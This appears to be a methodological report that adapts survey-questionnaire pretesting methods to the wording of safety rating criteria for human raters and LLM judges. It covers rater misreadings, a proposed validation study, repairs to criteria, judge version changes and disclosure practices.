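Felderer and colleagues compared four machine learning methods and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On questions held back from training, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 0.07 for both reliability and validity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final models explain 82% of the variation in reliability and 84% in validity, but only for the questions they were trained on.

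Even the held-back test may be too favorable. The questions come from just 56 core experimental designs across as many as 28 languages, and Felderer and colleagues do not mention whether they kept translations of a question together when they divided the data. If they did not, a model could have been trained on the Dutch version of a question and tested on the German one. Its error on an unfamiliar question would probably be larger.

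In their worst errors, the models severely overestimated the quality of several very poor questions, which are the ones a pretest most needs to find. The most important predictors were the question's topic and the type of concept, such as a feeling or an evaluation, and a question's author can usually change neither. Felderer and colleagues also warn that the predictions do not show how changing a feature of a question would affect its quality.

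In the study by Yan and colleagues, an early version of SQP tended to predict higher quality for the questions that experts rated worse (a correlation of 0.61), and its predictions had almost no correlation with the validity estimates (0.06). The test put SQP at a disadvantage because six of the 15 questions were about books and doctor visits, and SQP is trained only on questions about attitudes. The newer version might do better.

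SQP's "validity" can also be high when a question measures the wrong concept. For the question about jobs that was meant to measure views on income equality, *F* is the variation in opinions about jobs, so validity can be 0.75 or higher even though the question misses the intended concept. Saris makes the same point about latent class analysis and related models, which measure whatever the answers have in common and cannot determine whether that is the intended concept. He therefore recommends that people judge what a question measures before using models to evaluate its form.

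### The right outcome for safety ratings

The choice of outcome matters even more in safety evaluation, because a misreading shared by all raters can make an instrument look excellent. The calculation below uses the constructed evaluation, in which 200 of the 1,000 outputs are safe refusals of harmful requests. It compares two groups of raters. Those in the first group understand the criterion but mislabel 10% of items at random. Those in the second make no random errors, but they all judge the user's request as well as the response.

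| | Careless raters with the intended reading | Careful raters who share a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two rounds of rating | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with the correct labels | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Wrong labels | 10% | 20% |
| Measured rate (true rate 10%) | 18% | 30% |

The misread criterion has perfect reliability, and the other has poor reliability. A method that found this misreading would therefore get no credit in a study that used reliability to test pretest methods. The method might even score worse if the repaired wording made raters think harder and label less consistently.

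Latent class analysis would also give the misread criterion an error rate of zero, because a shared misreading violates the assumption of independent errors.

Checking labels by their correlation with a related measure could be even worse, because the check could favor labels based on a misreading. Suppose a team compares its labels with a separate measure of how harmful the users' requests are, reasonably assuming that dangerous requests lead to more dangerous responses. In this evaluation, the misreading raters' labels would correlate perfectly with that measure, while the correct labels would correlate with it at only 0.51.

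The outcome should therefore be the share of labels that differ from those the criterion's author fixed in advance. The team should count false "safe" and false "unsafe" labels separately for each type of item.

Authors can supply such labels only for cases they have decided. Where a criterion is still ambiguous, researchers should instead record whether the pretest revealed the ambiguity.

### A study that could settle the question for safety instruments

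This proposed design draws on the survey studies. Researchers would start with 48 safety criteria, write down the intended reading of each, and have each criterion's author label 50 outputs. The author would label them again a few weeks later, and the researchers would replace any output whose label changed. The outputs would include cases where a likely misreading would lead to a different label, such as safe refusals of harmful requests.

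The researchers would write a sound version of each criterion and a damaged one, planting the faults themselves as in Blair and Conrad's experiment on the number of interviews. A damaged version might omit what the rater should judge, hide an exception in a long paragraph or include an example that contradicts the rule. The researchers could use the sound versions to count false alarms.

Several teams would then pretest the criteria without knowing which were damaged. Each team would see 24 damaged and 24 sound criteria, and never both versions of the same one. The methods would include expert review, a checklist, cognitive interviews and trials with constructed cases. At least two independent teams would use each method, to separate the effect of the method from the team's skill. All teams would have the same budget. If each criterion were tested in 15 interviews and each interview covered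 eight criteria, a team using cognitive interviews would need 90 interviews for its 48 criteria.

Each team would list problems and also predict, for every criterion, the share of wrong labels, the items that would get them and the direction of the error. A specific prediction such as "raters will mark refusals unsafe because they count the request as part of the response" can be refuted by the data, while a comment such as "the term 'response' is unclear" is much harder to test.

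New raters, randomly assigned to versions, would then label the outputs. If 1,200 raters each applied four unrelated criteria, each of the 96 versions would have 50 raters. Suppose 30% of raters misread a criterion with damaged wording, 5% misread it with sound wording, and the misreading affects the labels for a fifth of the outputs. The damaged wording would then raise the share of wrong labels by five percentage points, and the study would measure that increase to within about three points. Collecting these labels is essential because a planted fault may not harm the data, as may have been the case with the damaged book question.

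The number of criteria matters more than the number of ratings when the aim is to compare predictions with errors. Yan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.56 between interview problems and unadjusted validity. With 15 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, even if the questions are independent. With 47 criteria, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. Showing that one method predicts better than another would generally take more criteria, so 48 is a minimum.

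For each method, the researchers would report how many harmful faults it found, how many harmless wordings it flagged and how closely its predictions matched the actual errors. Constructed cases would have an advantage, because comparing labels with the author's key closely resembles the outcome being predicted. To keep the comparison fair, the trial of constructed cases would need to use raters and outputs that are not in the main study.

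The researchers could give the same 96 versions to several LLM judges. Each judge would label every output under both versions, with repeated runs, and the researchers would compare the labels with the same key. This would show whether a pretest with people predicts a judge's errors or whether each judge needs its own pretest.

Researchers can plant only the faults they can imagine, so a second part of the study should use unaltered drafts from real evaluation teams, with each draft's author supplying the correct labels. Nobody would know how many faults these drafts contained, but the researchers could still test whether the drafts a method rated worst produced the most wrong labels.

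## Repairing a criterion and checking the repair

A pretest can show that raters count the user's request against the response, but it doesn't supply a better criterion. The criterion's author might add a sentence, rewrite the rule or include a worked example, and any of these changes could fail or cause a new misreading. Survey researchers who tested their own repairs often found little improvement.

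### Repairs that changed little

Barbara Forsyth, Jennifer Rothgeb and Gordon Willis ran the most direct test in 2004. They rewrote 12 of the 83 questions in the three-organization experiment, choosing the ones that expert review, the QAS checklist and cognitive interviews had flagged most consistently. They then randomly assigned people in a telephone survey to the original or the revised questions. Yan and colleagues summarize the results.

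| Sign of trouble | Change with the revised questions |
|---|---|
| Respondents' problems, as rated by interviewers | Fell significantly |
| Problems found by behavior coding | Fell, but not significantly |
| Missing answers | Fell, but not significantly |
| Interviewers' own problems, as rated by interviewers | Rose |

Only interviewers' opinions showed a clear gain, and the coded behavior did not confirm it. Presser and colleagues conclude that survey researchers have much better tools for diagnosing problems than for fixing them. One possible reason they report for the result is that the 12 questions were the most clearly faulty and often had several problems at once, so they needed complex revisions. Another is that the researchers did not retest the new wording with the methods that had found the faults. Rating tasks have no interviewer, so the rise in interviewers' problems may not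 apply to them, but the weak effect on respondents might.

Theresa DeMaio and Ashley Landreth compared three interviewing teams. Each team revised the questionnaire, and a fourth organization checked the repairs by testing all three revisions in new cognitive interviews. Only one team's version had fewer problems than the original. The other two may still have helped, because a count gives a trivial problem the same weight as a serious one.

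Presser and colleagues describe two ways to check a repaired survey question, and a safety team can use both. Repeating the method that found the fault shows whether that difficulty has gone away, but not whether the survey's results will change. Measuring the effect on results requires a split-ballot experiment with the old and new wording.

### Testing on a small budget

The US National Agricultural Statistics Service runs one survey that asks farmers about grain stored on their farms and another that asks commercial facilities about grain stored elsewhere. Data users worried that the agency was counting some grain twice. *Conducting Small-Scale Multimethod Questionnaire Evaluation* (Ridolfo and Thompson, 2023) describes how the agency tested both surveys with few staff and little money.

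The staff first held 16 remote cognitive interviews with farmers, who generally understood the questions and left out grain in commercial storage. Some said the phrase "on this operation" was essential to their understanding. The staff then coded the agency's existing recordings of 60 telephone interviews. Interviewers had made major changes to the wording in half the cases. In 20% of the interviews from one survey round and 33% from another, they neither read out key phrases, such as the reference date and the restriction to the farmer's own land, nor conveyed them earlier in the call. The respondents showed few signs of trouble, probably because their answers sounded plausible.

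Five interviews about the web form for commercial facilities found no major problems. Some large businesses sent files instead of the form, and a review of those files found inconsistent formats and missing data.

The questions for farmers therefore needed less revision than the telephone script and the interviewers' training. A rating task could have the same problem if the criterion is clear but the screen hides its second sentence. The agency's study ended with recommendations, so it can't show whether the repairs worked. Ridolfo and Thompson also could not tell whether the interviewers' changes had caused wrong answers. The work was cheap partly because the agency already recorded its calls and had procedures for remote interviews. A safety team may likewise already have logs of its raters' work.

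The U.S. Census Bureau's *Pretesting Questionnaires and Related Materials for Surveys and Censuses* (2003) requires the bureau to modify and retest any question that performs poorly in a test before using it. A question must "work," meaning that interviewers can administer it properly, respondents can understand and answer it, and it does not reduce cooperation.

*Statistical Quality Standard A2*, which the U.S. Census Bureau issued in 2010, requires a pretest for new instruments and for substantive changes to old ones. Cognitive interviews, behavior coding, debriefings and split-ballot experiments each satisfy the requirement. An expert review generally does not, because no respondents take part. A program that cannot run an acceptable pretest must apply for a waiver. By this standard, a safety team that only asked colleagues to read its criterion would not have pretested it.

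### A constructed pretest from draft to final wording

The following pretest is made up and uses the running example, "mark unsafe if the response is harmful." Another team could choose different thresholds but should set them in advance. Survey guidelines from the University of Michigan likewise advise researchers to plan how they will decide on changes to the instrument.

Before the pretest begins, the author writes down the intended reading and labels all the test items.

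| Step | What happens | What sends the instrument back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert review | Three colleagues label 12 awkward outputs separately, then compare notes | The author has not decided how to label a case |
| 2. First interviews | Ten untrained raters work at the real screen, think aloud and answer probes | Two raters share an unintended reading, or one raises an undecided case |
| 3. Revision | The author changes the wording and predicts which labels will change | The new text contradicts an example or another rule |
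| 4. Second interviews | Ten new raters use the revised instrument | The old misreading persists, or a new one meets the threshold from step 2 |
| 5. Constructed cases | Sixty new raters and the LLM judge label cases that separate the likely readings | Five raters fit the same unintended reading, or the judge mislabels three of ten cases of one kind |
| 6. Old and new wording | The team assigns raters to versions at random and runs the judge on both | The intended improvement does not appear, or another kind of error clearly increases |

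An undecided case goes back to the author for a decision. Any other failure leads to another revision, which has to go through step 4 again.

In the review, one colleague asks about a reply that refuses to help a user kill a dog but warns that a certain garden product is dangerous to dogs. The author decides that this reply is unsafe because it tells the user what to use. In the first interviews, three of the ten raters mark a plain refusal unsafe because the user wants to kill a dog, so the author adds a sentence to the criterion: "Ignore the user's request."

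With the new sentence, all ten raters in the second round correctly mark the plain refusal safe. But the sentence also leads five of them to misread the garden-product warning as safe, because without the request it looks like advice for pet owners. For the same reason, they mark the reply "Yes, that would work" safe, although the user had asked whether a certain poison would kill the dog.

The author replaces it with "Use the request to understand the response, but do not mark an item unsafe just because the request is harmful." Ten more raters try this version, and none misreads it. However, ten interviews still have at least a 35% chance of missing a misreading that affects 10% of raters.

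Step 5 is a stronger check because it includes more raters. It uses the two-by-two set and responses that are harmful only in light of the request. If 15% of raters share a misreading and the cases always reveal it, the criterion has a 96% chance of being sent back under the threshold of five in 60. That chance falls to 18% if only 5% of raters share the misreading. A team that wants to catch rarer misreadings needs more raters or a lower threshold, but a lower threshold will also send back more good criteria.

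To check the judge, the team can add slightly edited versions of the cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and must change when a minimal edit alters that quality. In the dog example, a refusal reworded more formally should stay "safe," while one edited to name an effective poison should become "unsafe." Agreement with human labels can't replace this test, because predictors that used only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets.

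The comparison in step 6 can be fairly small if it concentrates on the items that the repair should affect. Suppose 30% of raters mislabel a plain refusal under the old wording and 5% do so under the new one. If each rater labels one refusal, 36 raters per version give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Side effects are often smaller and therefore harder to detect. If the share of harmful responses that raters mark safe rises from 2% to 10%, the team needs 138 raters per version for the same chance of detecting the change.

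### What the total rate can hide

Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful responses in the constructed evaluation are harmful only in light of the request, and that the instruction "Ignore the user's request" leads raters to pass half of those. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

| | Original wording | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe refusals marked unsafe | 60 | 10 | 10 |
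| Harmful responses marked safe | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong labels in total | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Measured rate (true rate 10%) | 16.0% | 9.0% | 10.8% |

The first repair halves the number of wrong labels and brings the measured rate within one point of the true rate, but it misses a fifth of the harmful responses, while the original wording missed none. A team that looked only at totals would probably adopt the repair, even though it is worse than the original for finding dangerous outputs.

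Such side effects are hard to predict from the text, as Fowler's experiments with added examples showed. In a safety criterion, a worked example of a safe refusal could lead raters to mark all refusals as safe, including one that names a poison. Adding an example of an unsafe refusal might prevent this, but the team would have to test the two examples together.

People may also skip a longer instruction. In the agricultural survey, a few farmers did not read the introductory text and wrongly left out grain they were storing for others. *From Start to Pilot* describes a business questionnaire for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that had a similar problem because its instructions were in a separate booklet. The designers reworked sections of the form so that respondents would read the important instructions, and tested the changes in five rounds of cognitive interviews. They then mailed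 a complete pilot form to a sample of companies and debriefed respondents. For raters, a short reminder beside each output may therefore work better than another paragraph in the guidelines.

### When the wording works for people but not for the judge

A revised criterion can work for raters but still fail with the judge. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often kept applying a built-in standard of safety when the definition changed, and such a judge might keep marking refusals unsafe regardless of the new wording.

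The author can then write a different prompt for the judge while keeping the same intended reading and correct labels. Survey organizations similarly adapt questions for paper and telephone. *Statistical Quality Standard A2* requires a pretest of each version if the changes are meaningful, to make sure that people interpret them consistently. Applying this rule to LLM judges is an extrapolation, but a sensible one. The judge's prompt might include neutral labels or a rubric for the specific request, since both helped in the experiments described earlier. If no prompt works, the team can use another judge or have people rate the items the judge gets wrong.

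The prompt also needs retesting when the judge is replaced, even if the wording stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system for scoring proposals that switched from Mistral-Small 3.1 to version 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Choosing 30% at random would have replaced about 70% of the original selection on average, so little of the old ranking was left. The paper also warns against assuming that newer judges are stricter.

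Upgrading a judge also doesn't always make it more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a robust gain. Neither study was about safety criteria, but both show that a team cannot assume a new judge will apply a prompt as the old one did.

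A score can change when the evaluated model, the judge or its prompt changes. *Who Drifted* (2026), which examines how to tell a change in the evaluated model from a change in the judge, simulated two changes in judging. In one, a smaller model scored the responses with the same prompt. In the other, the original judge model received a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

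A safety team can separate these causes by keeping a fixed set of outputs with the old judge's labels. If the new judge labels these outputs differently, the evaluated model can't be the reason. The team should store the labels in advance because the provider may withdraw the old judge. It should also repeat step 5 with the new judge, because the stored labels show only whether the two judges agree.

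### Comparing new scores with old ones

A successful repair makes earlier scores harder to compare with later ones. In the constructed evaluation, moving to the final wording lowers the measured rate from 16.0% to 10.8%, although the evaluated model has not changed. A reader who didn't know about the new wording could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

The U.S. Census Bureau recommends split-ballot experiments to measure how much of a change in a survey's results comes from the redesign. A safety team has an advantage here because it can keep earlier models' outputs and rerate them with the final wording. This takes more work than subtracting 5.2 points from every old score, but it is more accurate. The safer model from the earlier example has 50 harmful responses and 250 refusals, and scores 12.5% under the original wording. Subtracting 5.2 points would give 7.3%, but rerating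 would give about 6.2%, because the safer model has more refusals that could be mislabeled under the original wording.

If the team has not kept the old outputs, it should start a new series and mark the break. If it has too many to rate again, it can rate a random sample from each model and report the margin of error.

### What to disclose

According to Presser and colleagues, published survey reports usually do not mention whether anyone pretested the questionnaire. The Census Bureau's current standard requires enough documentation to replicate and evaluate an instrument's development, and the bureau must release it on request unless the law or administrative restrictions prevent this. For LLM judges, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results for separate parts of a dataset, tests for bias, estimates of whether errors are correlated, and records of the procedure. The following list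 adapts these ideas to a safety evaluation:

- the full instrument, including the judge's prompt and any wording that only raters saw
- the intended reading of each criterion, with the author's labels for some borderline cases
- the pretest methods, the number of rounds, and how many people took part and how the team recruited them
- the problems that the pretest found, the changes that followed and the problems that remain
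- the final version's error rates on constructed cases, separately for false "safe" and false "unsafe" labels and for raters and each judge
- the judge's exact model version and settings, and the items that it refused to label
- any change of wording or judge since the last published score, and its effect on the same outputs

A team that did no pretest should disclose that as well. A team may have good reason to keep some constructed cases private, since a developer could train a judge on the published ones. In that case, it can publish a few examples of each kind and the results for the whole set.
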